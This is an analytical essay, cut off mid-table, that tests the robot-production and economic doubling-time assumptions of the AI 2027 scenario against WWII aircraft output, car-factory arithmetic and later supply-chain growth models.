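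Weight can be a misleading guide to how hard something is to build, as aircraft show. New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024) quotes the engineering writer Brian Potter's estimate that before the war a pound of aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much to build as a pound of car. Workers assembled each plane largely by hand. If a kilogram of robot took 30 to 40 times as much effort as a kilogram of car, the 3.1 million humanoids a month would fall to between 77,000 and 103,000. Mass production would lower the ratio over time, as it did for aircraft, but the scenario allows only a few months for that.

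The parts needed to build a million robots a month depend on the mix of machines. Car plants could build self-driving vehicles with parts from their existing suppliers, but building mostly humanoids would require a parts industry that barely exists.

### What superintelligent managers could speed up

The AI Futures Project accepts that its conversion is faster than any in history, and attributes the speed to AI management. In its February note, AIs on video calls through workers' phones explain which piece to install where. They also call every relevant supplier to track the location and progress of everything the factory needs. By May, the story has them calling potential suppliers too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company could hire people who knew nothing about construction and have an AI talk them through every step, turning each of them into a kind of "moist robot".

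Training was a constraint in the war. According to Potter's 2024 essay *How to Build 300,000 Airplanes in Five Years*, employment in the airframe industry rose from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943. The great majority of those workers were new to the job, and expert coaching from the first day could have saved months. Tracking suppliers would also help, since one missing part can stop a line. In podcast host Dwarkesh Patel's April 2025 interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, Alexander said that a SpaceX rocket may have 10,000 parts in its supply chain and that Elon Musk has time to chase only a few, whereas a superintelligence could assign a copy of itself to each part.

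Neither kind of help makes a lathe cut faster. A short formula shows how much that matters. If better management can shorten a share f of the time that a conversion takes, and makes that share s times faster, then

new time = old time × [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

If only half the time is open to improvement (f = 0.5), even a perfect manager can at most double the speed, because the other half takes as long as before. A fivefold speed-up is possible only if f is at least 0.8, which means that at least four fifths of the wartime delay came from poor planning, untrained workers, missing parts and slow decisions, and at most a fifth from cutting metal and moving machines. Yet the AI Futures Project writes that the bottleneck for the new robots is physical, since equipment has to arrive, and machines and robots have to be made and moved.

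Much of the physical waiting, however, is queueing. A machine tool that takes two weeks to build may arrive a year after the order because the maker has other customers. A clever buyer with unlimited money can jump the queue, find a used machine or redesign the part to suit a tool already on the factory floor. So the share of time open to improvement could be high. The fivefold figure depends on that share, but nobody on either side has measured it.

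### Musk's datacentre and the factor of five

The February note offers one piece of evidence that good management can achieve such a speed-up. According to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, in about 10% of the usual time in 2024. The AI Futures Project says the scenario's superintelligences are as far above Musk as he is above ordinary managers of datacentre construction, and that they also think faster. But it takes Huang's claim "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would have forecast much faster growth if it had taken the claim at face value.

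The caution is justified. Nvidia sold xAI the chips for Colossus, so Huang was praising a very large customer. The comparison also favors the scenario more than it appears to. xAI did, in a sense, convert a disused appliance factory, but it filled the building with finished computers that other companies had made, whereas a robot factory has to make its product. Colossus is good evidence that a determined buyer can install equipment quickly, but it shows little about how quickly anyone can expand the supply of that equipment.

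The argument also depends heavily on how much faster Musk is than an ordinary manager. If he is k times faster, and a superintelligence is k times faster than him, then the superintelligence is k² times faster than the ordinary manager. Huang's 10% means k = 10 and a hundredfold speed-up, which nobody on the project believes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo used a much lower value. He reasoned that if Musk can transform an industry twice as fast as other titans of industry, a superintelligence should be able to do it at least twice as fast as Musk. That gives a factor of four, and he said this sort of reasoning led the team to guess "maybe like five times faster". A commenter on Todd's essay had proposed the same factor in January 2025. With k = 1.5, the speed-up falls to 2.25.

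Kokotajlo supports the idea by pointing to the spread of human ability. The best managers are much better than those at the 90th percentile, who are noticeably better than average ones. If a hard limit on speed were close, the best managers would be bunched just below it. They aren't, so the limit is probably some way off. This is a sound reason to think that a superintelligence would beat Musk, but it doesn't show by how much. It also works only if the spread comes from skill at the task. SpaceX has moved faster than its rivals partly because of how it manages people, but also because the older companies worked under government contracts that gave them little reason to hurry.

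The baseline is also a problem, because the AI Futures Project multiplies the speed of the wartime conversion, and ordinary managers did not run wartime industry. Alexander names talented leadership as one reason Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, moved so quickly. If the war effort already had people of Musk's calibre, Kokotajlo's reasoning gives a factor of two over the wartime pace, and a factor of four or five only over ordinary managers. In the Patel interview, however, Alexander described the same conversion as "kind of a comedy of errors". A superintelligence could save more time if errors caused much of the delay.

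### The wartime record

According to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, American factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) gives about 6,000 military aircraft for 1940. The usual totals for 1941, 1942 and 1943 are roughly 19,000, 48,000 and 86,000.

| Year | US military aircraft built | Compared with the year before |
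|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 921 | – |
| 1940 | about 6,000 | not comparable |
| 1941 | about 19,000 | 3.2 times |
| 1942 | about 48,000 | 2.5 times |
| 1943 | about 86,000 | 1.8 times |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 times |

The figure for 1939 probably leaves out planes built for foreign governments, so the jump to 1940 looks larger than it was. Weight is a more consistent measure than the number of planes, because a four-engined bomber counts for more than a trainer. By weight, output in Potter's essay grows 64-fold between 1939 and 1944, which is six doublings in five years, or one every ten months.

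Growth slowed in 1944 because the armed forces had enough planes. According to *World War II*, a history on the GlobalSecurity reference site, factories built more than 9,000 aircraft in March 1944, and by that spring they were building more than anyone could use. American industry could therefore have built more than it did at the peak, which came almost four years after President Roosevelt asked the country, in 1940, to prepare to build at least 50,000 planes a year.

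AI 2027 cites Willow Run more than any other case. Ford took on the job of building B-24 bombers in early 1941, broke ground that spring and finished its first complete bomber in the autumn of 1942. By the end of that year it had finished only a few dozen. MiGFlug's *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour* (2026) says that in spring 1944 a B-24 left the mile-long line every 63 minutes. MiGFlug, a company that sells rides in fighter jets, also says the plant ran around the clock, seven days a week. At that pace it would have made nearly 700 bombers a month, but its best month was somewhat over 400, so the rate of one an hour applies only to the hours when the line was working. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's trade body, credits Willow Run with the greatest weight of airframes that any single plant made in a year.

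The table below divides the wartime times by five, the factor in AI 2027, and by three, a factor that Alexander gave in the Patel interview.

| Wartime change | Time taken | Three times faster | Five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run, from breaking ground to the first complete bomber | about 18 months | 6 months | under 4 months |
| All US aircraft, to ten times the 1940 rate | about 30 months | 10 months | 6 months |
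| Willow Run, from the request to a bomber an hour | about 36 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| All US aircraft, from mid-1940 to the peak month | about 45 months | 15 months | 9 months |

In the slowdown ending, special economic zones are running three months after they are announced, which is close to a fivefold speed-up of Willow Run's first stage. But output reaches a million robots a month only four or five months after the announcement, which is too fast for a fivefold speed-up. Using Alexander's figure of three years for Willow Run, four months would require a ninefold speed-up and five months about a sevenfold one. The tenfold rise in total aircraft output is a less demanding comparison, but even that would require a speed-up of six to seven and a half times.

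The race ending fits better. It reaches a million robots a month about six months after the zones appear in the story, which a fivefold speed-up of the total aircraft record would allow. That is twelve months after superintelligence arrives, which matches Willow Run at three times the speed. Alexander made the same comparison in the Patel interview. He said production would reach a million robots a month about a year after superintelligences began to want them, because the fastest conversion in history took three years and a superintelligence might do it three times faster "if everything goes right". The printed note gives a factor of five instead of three. Both factors can be right if they measure from different starting points, and the race ending allows for that, but the slowdown ending fits neither factor.

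Kokotajlo and Alexander didn't seem to agree fully on the pace. Alexander told Patel that they had recently argued about whether a million robots a month was possible after a year. Alexander thought Tesla made about a quarter as many cars, and Kokotajlo answered that this was "only 4x", and for Tesla alone. Tesla built about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so the multiple is nearer seven. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who wrote up the scenario's story, said he was sceptical of its industrial timetable, in which superintelligence could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three. He gave no specific objections, writing that he was relying on vague heuristics while his colleagues had done their homework.

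### How well the comparison fits

AI 2027 describes wartime production as a conversion of car factories, but much of the expansion took place in new ones. Willow Run was a new building on farmland. Fredrickson and Roper describe another new plant in *This hastily constructed plant produced 6,608 bombers during World War II*, and they report that a defence commission decided in 1940 that the country needed a massive expansion of factory space and workforce. Car companies did bring their managers, engineers and experience of mass production. Buick, Chevrolet, Dodge, Ford, Packard and Studebaker joined the three prewar aircraft engine makers, and together they made 808,000 engines for the army's air forces, according to Smithsonian magazine. But engine plants grew from 1.7 million to 75 million square feet of floor space by the end of the war, according to Potter's essay. Old car plants could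 not have supplied all of that space, and companies built some of the largest factories in the world.

Converting an existing car plant would save the months that Ford spent on a building, and robots are smaller than bombers, so they would fit in a car plant. But the war is a poor guide to how long it takes to refit a car line for a different product, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, because the wartime record mostly shows how fast a rich country can build and staff new factories when cost is not a constraint.

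Ford also started with an existing design. Another company had developed the B-24, which had been flying for more than a year when Ford took on the work. Even so, Ford lost time because it had cut expensive steel dies (the shaped tools that press metal parts) for a bomber that the army kept changing. In the scenario, the robots are still being designed when conversion begins, and the AIs make decades of design progress by May. Every improvement that alters a part can make a tool useless. A superintelligence could freeze the design early and accept a worse robot, or design parts that general-purpose machines can cut without special tools, but those machines are slower at high volume. The AI Futures Project doesn't discuss this conflict between improving the design quickly and tooling up quickly.

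The amount of material needed favours the scenario. A million 65 kg humanoids a month would weigh 65,000 tonnes, while a tenth of today's car industry handles around 200,000 tonnes a month. General Aviation News puts the airframes and spare parts that America built between mid-1940 and August 1945 at more than 2.8 billion pounds, or about 1.3 million tonnes, which averages around 20,000 tonnes a month. The scenario therefore requires about three times the monthly weight of the wartime air programme, from an economy far larger than America's was then.

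Patel raised the opposite worry, that bombers must have been much less sophisticated than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that the bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than today's car factories. By part count, the bomber was harder to build. According to MiGFlug, a B-24 had 1.2 million parts, including more than 300,000 rivets, while a humanoid probably has some thousands. A humanoid is hard to build because it needs precise gears that must run for thousands of hours without slack. Modern machine tools are far more precise than those of 1941, but they take a long time to make, and few companies make them.

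Kokotajlo also gave 80,000 Hours a more recent example. Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, and he guessed, without being certain, that it made perhaps a few hundred a year when the war began. Even if the starting figure was ten times higher, the growth was enormous. But small drones are simple machines, and Ukraine has built them largely from motors, batteries and electronics that Chinese factories were already producing in bulk. The aircraft engine industry had to create its capacity first, and its output rose only tenfold during the Second World War.

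When his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new technology, Kokotajlo said that these would slow the robots down "enormously" and that this was why the build-up took a whole year. He also argued that the wartime base rate already includes ordinary bottlenecks, because people faced and overcame them in the 1940s. Critics would therefore have to name a specific obstacle that superintelligence could not get round, and he said nobody had yet proposed one that was tight enough. That burden of proof is fair for bottlenecks that also existed in the 1940s. But a shortage of precision gearboxes for joints is new, so the wartime rate can't reflect it. Epoch AI has since measured how other industries responded to sudden surges in demand, which gives a broader base of evidence than one war.

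## How the scenario reaches a doubling time of about a year

Once converted factories are making a million robots a month, further growth depends on how quickly robots can build more factories, mines and power plants. The AI Futures Project estimates that this robot economy would double in about a year if it had to rely on its own output. The scenario includes no calculation of this figure. Its box on the robot economy lists things that grow at rates from very slow to very fast, and readers have to work out which of them the estimate is based on.

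### From national economies to ocean algae

The modern human economy takes about twenty years to double, though China and some other fast-developing countries have at times managed it in under ten. A car factory today needs less than a year to turn out cars that together weigh about as much as the factory itself. From these comparisons, the AI Futures Project reasons that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year, provided it didn't start to run out of raw materials.

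The other items are living things. Plants and insects can double their numbers in weeks, and the project thinks robots might eventually be designed well enough for their economy to double as fast. Bacteria can double in hours. The most extreme example is an imaginary, indigestible alga that doubles twice a day and covers the whole ocean surface in two months, while specially made predators turn it into useful products for floating factories.

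Only the car factory supports the one-year figure. It is the only item in which an industrial process makes heavy machines, and its "less than a year" is close to the story's "about a year". The project measures the acceleration against the human economy, and uses the living things to show how far the doubling time might fall later. It uses the word "eventually" for both the economy that doubles in weeks and the alga.

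The alga calculation is correct. A cell a hundredth of a millimetre across would need about 82 doublings to cover the ocean's 360 million square kilometres, which takes six weeks at two doublings a day. But real algal blooms stop when they have used up the iron, nitrogen or phosphorus in the water, and an indigestible alga would face the same limit. Plants and bacteria prove that matter can copy itself within weeks, but they build themselves from air, water and dissolved nutrients at ordinary temperatures, without smelting metal. An economy of steel, copper and silicon would have to change its materials as well as its designs to grow as they do.

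### The weight of a car factory

The AI Futures Project describes its sum for the car factory as "quick napkin math". It had no figure for the weight of Tesla's factory in Shanghai, so it borrowed the weight per square foot of the Empire State Building:

365,000 tons ÷ 2.77 million sq ft ≈ 0.132 tons per sq ft

0.132 tons × 4.5 million sq ft ≈ 590,000 tons of factory

750,000 cars a year × 2 tons = 1.5 million tons of cars a year

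590,000 ÷ 1.5 million ≈ 0.39 years

By this estimate, the factory makes its own weight in cars in a little under five months. The project concludes only that the factory probably weighs well under a million tons and therefore takes less than a year to do this, which is a safe claim. The weight estimate is probably too high, because it borrows a figure from a skyscraper, which needs stronger supports than a low factory. Tesla also made more than 900,000 cars there in each of 2023 and 2024, and at that rate the time falls to about four months.

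If the factory could continuously turn its cars into more factory, it would double even sooner, because each addition would start work before the full copy was ready. The factory makes about 2.5 times its own weight a year. With a = 2.5 and everything reinvested, the formula T ≈ 0.69 ÷ (s × a) gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. The scenario's doubling time of about a year is almost four times as long. The project doesn't explain the difference, but a longer time makes sense, because the calculation leaves out most of what a self-copying economy has to copy.

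One omission is that the Shanghai plant makes cars, not the presses, welding robots, paint shops and building that a second plant would need. Comparing weights doesn't capture this difference well, because much of a factory's weight is concrete, which is easy to make, while its machine tools weigh little but take skilled work and long waits to obtain.

The plant also buys its steel, glass, chips and much else from other companies. Those companies depend on mines, smelters, chemical works and power stations, and all of these would have to double too. The calculation also leaves out the roughly 20,000 people who work at the plant. A new worker takes about two decades to grow up, so a robotic economy has to build a replacement for each person at the plant. Finally, machines wear out, and a new plant produces nothing during construction.

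A one-year doubling time does leave room for some of the supply chain. An economy that doubles in a year has to produce about 69% of its weight annually, so an output of 1.5 million tons could support about 2.2 million tons of plant. Subtracting the car factory leaves about 1.6 million tons for the mines, mills, power stations and everything else behind it, or a little over 2.5 tons for each ton of car factory. It is hard to judge by weight whether that is enough, since nobody seems to have weighed a supply chain, but economists have valued one in dollars.

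### Counting the whole supply chain

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), published sixteen months after AI 2027, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. The essay summarises a series of longer posts. Binder works for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report on explosive growth. He therefore belongs to the same small circle as the researchers AI 2027 cites, but his main inputs are US government statistics.

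A rough version of the calculation needs only a capital-to-output ratio, meaning the value of an economy's buildings and equipment divided by what it produces in a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the second of the posts, values American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. American output in 2017, the year of the production data he used, was about $19.5 trillion. The ratio is therefore about 2.6, which means that each dollar of equipment and buildings yields about 39 cents of output a year. With a term w for the share that wears out each year, the formula for the doubling time becomes

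T ≈ 0.69 ÷ (s × a − w)

Here a is 0.39, and w is about 0.06. China has invested around two fifths of its output for many years, and it had farm workers to fill its new factories. With s = 0.4, the formula gives a doubling time of about seven years, close to what China achieved in its fastest decades. If the economy reinvested everything (s = 1) and never ran short of workers, it would double in about 2.1 years.

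Including the supply chain lengthens the doubling time from about three months to about two years. Reaching one year would require each dollar of capital to produce about 75 cents a year, nearly twice as much as it does now. That increase is fairly plausible, because much of the $50 trillion consists of houses, shops, offices and hospitals, and a robot economy focused on growth wouldn't build many of those. It could also run its factories at night.

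*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* replaces the single ratio with tables for 398 industries, which show what each buys from every other to make a dollar's worth of its product. Other data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. The paper then calculates the mix of industries that allows the fastest growth, with every industry growing at the same rate and total output just enough to supply all the inputs, replace worn-out equipment and expand each industry. This maximum growth rate is a concept from the mathematician John von Neumann. The method covers the suppliers that the car-factory calculation leaves out, because the tables include both a steel mill's need for machinery and a machine maker's need for steel.

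The table gives the resulting rates, which compound continuously, so that 0.69 divided by the rate is the doubling time.

| Assumption | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, factories keep today's hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and chips replace labour, factories keep today's hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Robots and chips replace labour, factories run at emergency levels | 0.79 | 0.9 years |

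The cost of replacing workers has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 humanoid robot working nearly round the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if the robots and the computing needed to replace labour both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running today's hours.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. According to the post, Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and robot crews working day and night would finish most structures in three to six months. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they would wait two to three months before they produced anything. In a simple model, if new plant starts work L years after the economy commits the materials, the growth rate g falls until g × e^(g × L) equals the rate without delays. If that rate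 is 0.79 and the delay is three months, g is about 0.67, and the doubling time lengthens from ten and a half months to just over twelve.

This is much better support for "about a year" than the car factory provides. The AI Futures Project used a crude method to get its number, and a careful calculation over the whole supply chain has since given nearly the same one. However, the rate assumes that the economy reinvests everything, and Binder finds that it would double only every 20 months if half its output went to people. The industries in the tables are also broad, so a tight bottleneck inside one of them could go unnoticed. A commenter on the post suggested advanced chip production, which is complex and slow to expand. The reply was that chips are only a small part of the equipment an economy needs and that more spending could make up for long lead times, but that a bottleneck might be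 hidden inside a larger sector.

### What trade with people adds

The one-year doubling time is for a hypothetical robot economy that runs without the human economy. In the scenario, the special economic zones at the end of 2028 still buy from the human economy, hire its workers and receive trillions of dollars from Wall Street, all of which shortens their actual doubling time.

The reason is that purchases add to growth without first having to come out of the zones' own production. If K is the value of the robot economy's equipment, F the value of what it buys from outside in a year, and g its growth rate from its own output, then

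growth rate = g + F ÷ K

When the robot economy is small, F ÷ K is large and accounts for most of the growth rate. As K grows, the same purchases add less to that rate. If g is 0.69, which on its own gives a one-year doubling time, and investors supply $2 trillion of equipment and materials a year, a robot economy with $1 trillion of equipment would double in four months. One with $10 trillion would take ten months, and one with $50 trillion would take eleven and a half. The shorter doubling time is therefore temporary, as the project expects.

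In this example, growing from $1 trillion of equipment to the $50 trillion that America owns today would take nearly four years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* reaches a similar figure with a similar model. If an economy diverted 13% of its output into a self-copying sector, total output would double in about five years. If it diverted only 0.1%, doubling would take about twelve years, so cutting the outside investment to less than a hundredth adds only about seven years. More outside investment brings the explosion forward but doesn't change the robot economy's eventual growth rate.

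The project also expects the young robot economy to cannibalise what people already own. The post tests a version of this for the whole American economy by letting a planner tear down buildings and machinery and reuse the parts, as long as nobody's living standards fall. Even with unrealistically good salvage, this saves at most a few months on the first doubling of energy output. Most existing buildings and machinery are used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. A newcomer with $1 trillion of equipment could still buy plenty of second-hand machines, so the project's claim probably holds only for the first few doublings.

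Most of the delay comes from the make-up of the existing economy. America produces many consumer goods and services but little of the machinery and metal that make up a self-copying economy. In the post's model, with industry already running at emergency levels, machinery and metal output doubles within months. Energy takes 2.4 years to double, or about four with realistic construction delays, because power stations need so much equipment. The next doubling takes about half as long. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year. At a one-year doubling time, AI 2027's factories would have built that many by the end of 2029, about eighteen months after the zones appear in the race ending. The two counts include different machines, but AI 2027's early growth is more than twice as fast as the model allows with today's production methods.

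### Why the authors don't expect raw materials to run out

The doubling times in the box of less than a year and of a few weeks hold only if the robot economy has enough raw materials. The AI Futures Project thinks it will. At first the robot economy would draw on human mines. By the time it outgrew them, millions of superintelligences would have prospected for new deposits and invented ways to use them, such as robots that strip-mine the seabed and chemical processes that get more out of raw ore. The factories would also have built mining machines and solar panels in advance.

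For metals, the conclusion seems right even without the new inventions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that the poorer ores mined over the first several doublings would require two to three times as much equipment for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, and about one and a half times as much for iron. Because mining is only about 1% of output, this lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 and adds roughly a week to the doubling time.

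An economy four times its present size would largely have exhausted the world's oil reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. AI 2027 includes solar panels and mentions fusion as a possibility, so it relies on superintelligence to make clean energy much cheaper as well as to find ore.

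Neither argument fully accounts for how long mines take to open. Today it often takes more than ten years, though much of that goes on exploration, permits and finance, which superintelligent prospectors and waived rules might speed up. There would be some time to open mines if the doubling time were a year, but almost none if it were a month.

### An acceleration of 1.5 orders of magnitude

The box ends by summarizing the same growth differently, as an acceleration of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The AI Futures Project measures this acceleration by the doubling time, which implies a doubling about every 7.6 months.

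Rounding doesn't explain the gap between 7.6 months and a year, because any value from 1.4 to 1.6 orders of magnitude gives a doubling time of six to ten months. The project doesn't define the acceleration as a multiple of the annual percentage growth rate, but if it did, the gap would nearly vanish. Today's growth of 3.5% times 32 is 112% a year, which doubles output in about eleven months. The difference could also come from trade, which the one-year figure leaves out.

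The 7.6-month doubling time also appears to describe the whole economy, and robots are at first a small part of it. If robots produced 2% of world output and doubled every year, they would add only about two percentage points to world growth in the first year. The whole economy can double in 7.6 months only once robots produce nearly everything. By then trade with people no longer helps much, so the robot economy would have to grow at that rate by itself.

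That seems possible for an economy with better production methods than today's. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* adds improvements such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and, for each product, the least costly production method recorded in American tables since 1947. Its central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months with full reinvestment, and 7.6 months is near the slow end of that range. People have already used all of these methods, whereas in AI 2027 superintelligences also design new ones.

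### From a million a month to a crowded ocean

AI 2027 gives no output figures after 2028, but the race ending's geography provides a check. Production is at a million robots a month at the end of 2028. By early 2030, about fourteen months later, the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and "large parts of the ocean". If monthly output grows with a doubling time of T years, the number of robots built during 2029 is

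12 million × (T ÷ 0.69) × (2^(1/T) − 1)

The table applies this to four doubling times, with the robots spread over a tenth of the ocean (36 million square kilometres), a modest reading of "large parts".

| Doubling time | Robots built in 2029 | Monthly output at the end of 2029 | Robots per square kilometre of a tenth of the ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 million | 2 million | 0.5 |
| 7.6 months | 22 million | 3 million | 0.6 |
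| 3 months | 65 million | 16 million | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 5.9 billion | 4.1 billion | about 160 |

Only the one-month doubling time produces enough robots to fill the ocean, and even then each would have a patch of water about 80 metres square to itself. At three months there would be fewer than two robots per square kilometre, so the ocean would look empty.

Factories also take up space, so the test should include them. The Shanghai plant has a floor area of about 0.42 square kilometres. Sixteen such plants could make 12 million robots a year if they made one robot in place of each car, and they would cover less than seven square kilometres. If mines, mills, power stations and storage yards need a hundred times as much land, the robot economy covers about 670 square kilometres at the end of 2028. Growing from there to a tenth of the ocean in fourteen months takes nearly sixteen doublings,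 or one every 27 days. If a hundredth of the ocean is enough, the doubling time rises only to 34 days.

Floating solar panels would cover water more cheaply than factories, and people already make solar panels in great numbers. But all the panels in the world when AI 2027 came out would have covered somewhat over 10,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the ocean would take eleven or twelve more doublings, or one about every five weeks.

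All these estimates are close to a month. The story starts with a doubling time of about a year, so if the doubling time fell gradually, it would have to end well below a month to produce that average. If it fell by the same percentage each month, it would have to reach about a week by early 2030. The robot economy would then be growing as fast as the insects in the project's list, little more than a year after the point in the story where the project compares it with a car factory. An economy that doubles every month also grows 240 times as fast as the present one, a difference of 2.4 orders of magnitude, whereas the project says its story depicts about 1.5.

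At that pace, with output doubling every month, factories would make about 3 billion robots in the last month of 2029. At 65 kg each, the robots alone would weigh more than all the steel the world now makes in a month, and the factories and panels would need materials too. The robot economy would therefore have to outgrow human mines and mills within 2029, and the superintelligences would have only months to open new ones.

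The events around the ocean claim require much slower growth. The special economic zones are overcrowded by late 2029, which a robot economy could achieve by doubling once a year. China's first zone, in Shenzhen, covered only about 330 square kilometres when it opened, and such an economy could crowd several zones of that size. In the spring of 2030 the AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels in about three months. The ice sheets cover some 16 million square kilometres, so an economy that already filled a tenth of the ocean could do this with a doubling time of around five months.

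"Large parts of the ocean" is therefore the outlier. The phrase may be loose writing, or it may mean that the AIs had claimed those waters without covering them. The slowdown ending has no such passage, so its robot economy could double every 7.6 months, or even every year, without contradicting the story. In the race ending, the one-year figure can describe only the first months of the robot economy. Nearly all the growth happens at faster speeds, for which AI 2027 cites plants, insects and bacteria as precedents.

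## Objections to the speed, and the replies

Seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, Forethought published *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. The note and AI 2027 use different methods but both arrive at a doubling time of about a year for the first robot factories. People from the AI 2027 team argued with Davidson and Hadshar in the comments. Other critics doubt that physical industry could grow nearly that fast.

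### Forethought's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical industry to take off later and more slowly than AI. Millions of copies of a newly trained AI can run at once, while a complex factory takes a year or more to build. They also think robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. They divide the take-off into stages, each with its own speed.

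| Stage | Speed in *The Industrial Explosion* | Closest match in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Output rises about tenfold, once, within a few years | AIs coach factory workers in May 2028; no figure for the gain |
| Robots run and build factories without people | Doubling time of about a year at first | Doubling time of about a year at the end of 2028, without trade |
| Nanotechnology (machines that build on a very small scale) | Doubling time of days or weeks | Doubling "eventually" in weeks, as plants and insects do |

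The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. AI coaching might make ordinary manual workers twice as productive, AI planning might make firms three times as productive, and office workers who move into manual jobs might double the workforce. The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. But output also depends on machines, so doubling the workers in a car factory without adding presses would not double the number of cars. David Manheim, another researcher, argued that the gain could instead be larger, because the coaching estimate assumes that ability follows a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, coaching could add much more. Todd replied that studies of manual output usually do find bell curves.

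For the robot factories, Forethought estimates how long equipment takes to produce its own value. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, which gives roughly two years. (The note has billions for both figures, an obvious slip.) Labour takes about half of that value, but a factory without people could run all night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this more than makes up for labour's share. Better management might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, so they settle on a year or less. They thank Binder for suggesting the approach, so his later calculation for 398 industries is a more careful version of the same idea and not independent support for it.

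They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, would do so in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories would cost far more than the factory rent included in today's robot price, and building them in weeks would be very expensive. They then halve the estimate because AI would do the office work for almost nothing. They give this method less weight, and its corrections are larger than the differences it would need to detect.

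The appendix ends by putting the first doubling times at "a few years", although the rest of the note gives about one year. With a three-year doubling time, AI 2027's million robots a month would grow to only 1.6 million after two years, instead of four million. The best evidence would come from factories that already run almost without people. If their equipment produces its own value within a year, the shorter doubling time is plausible.

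The note forecasts a clearly slower start to robot production than AI 2027 does. Davidson and Hadshar expect that making millions of humanoids will take years even after someone has developed a perfect one, whereas in AI 2027 production reaches a million new robots a month within a year of superintelligence.

### How quickly the doubling time could shrink

Forethought expects growth to speed up because of the experience curve, the regular fall in unit cost as total production grows. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories produce twice as many and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries. Cost halves after 1 to 2.5 doublings of total production in hardware, 2 to 10 in energy and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They guess 1 to 5 for robots. Todd's figure, a 20% fall in cost per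 doubling, corresponds to about 3 doublings.

If k is the number of doublings that halves the cost, then

T = T₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^(−1/k)

where T is the doubling time once there are N robots, and T₀ is the doubling time at the start, with N₀ robots. This formula implies that the doubling time falls by the same amount every year, namely 0.69 ÷ k of a year. That makes it easy to put dates on the acceleration, which the note does not do.

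| Doublings that halve the cost (k) | Time for the doubling time to fall from a year to a month | Growth in the number of robots meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 years | 12-fold |
| 3 | 4 years | about 1,700-fold |
| 5 | 6.6 years | about 250,000-fold |

Even on the fastest of these curves, the robot economy would grow only about fivefold in the fourteen months from the end of 2028 to early 2030, while filling a tenth of the ocean would require roughly 50,000-fold growth.

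Davidson and Hadshar also use the curve to estimate a top speed. Five percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids as efficient as human bodies, a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. Over that billionfold increase, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days if k is 5, to a few hours if k is 3, and to less than a second if k is 1. No factory could move material that fast, so at least the steepest curve must flatten long before then. Davidson and Hadshar base their top speed more on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from January 2026, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might set.

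### What a superintelligence learns from each robot

The comments on Forethought's note include a long exchange about the experience curve. The questioner is almost certainly Kokotajlo, who begins by comparing the note with "what I expect and AI 2027 depicts" and guesses that its authors expect things to go two to four times slower. Davidson, who did the original thinking for the note, is probably the person who replied that the two sides did not seem too far apart.

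Kokotajlo argued that the curve itself should depend on intelligence. Human engineers need 1 to 2.5 doublings to halve costs in hardware, and a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. A superintelligence should need fewer in both, because it can learn more from each experiment. (The figure for chips measures research spending, not the number of chips made, so the two examples aren't directly comparable.)

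Davidson thought a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot, but that this would be a one-time gain. Each robot would count as ten, and after that costs would fall along the same curve as before. In his example, the doubling time reaches a month at 100 billion robots with human intelligence and at 10 billion with superintelligence.

To estimate the time saved, suppose the robot economy starts with 12 million robots, which is a year's output at AI 2027's rate, and a doubling time of one year. For the doubling time to fall to one month by 100 billion robots, cost must halve every 3.6 doublings, which is within Forethought's range. The last row of the table shows a version of Kokotajlo's view, in which the superintelligence gets no one-time gain but needs only half as many doublings to halve the cost.

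| Assumption | Robots when the doubling time reaches one month | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Human learning | 100 billion | 4.8 years |
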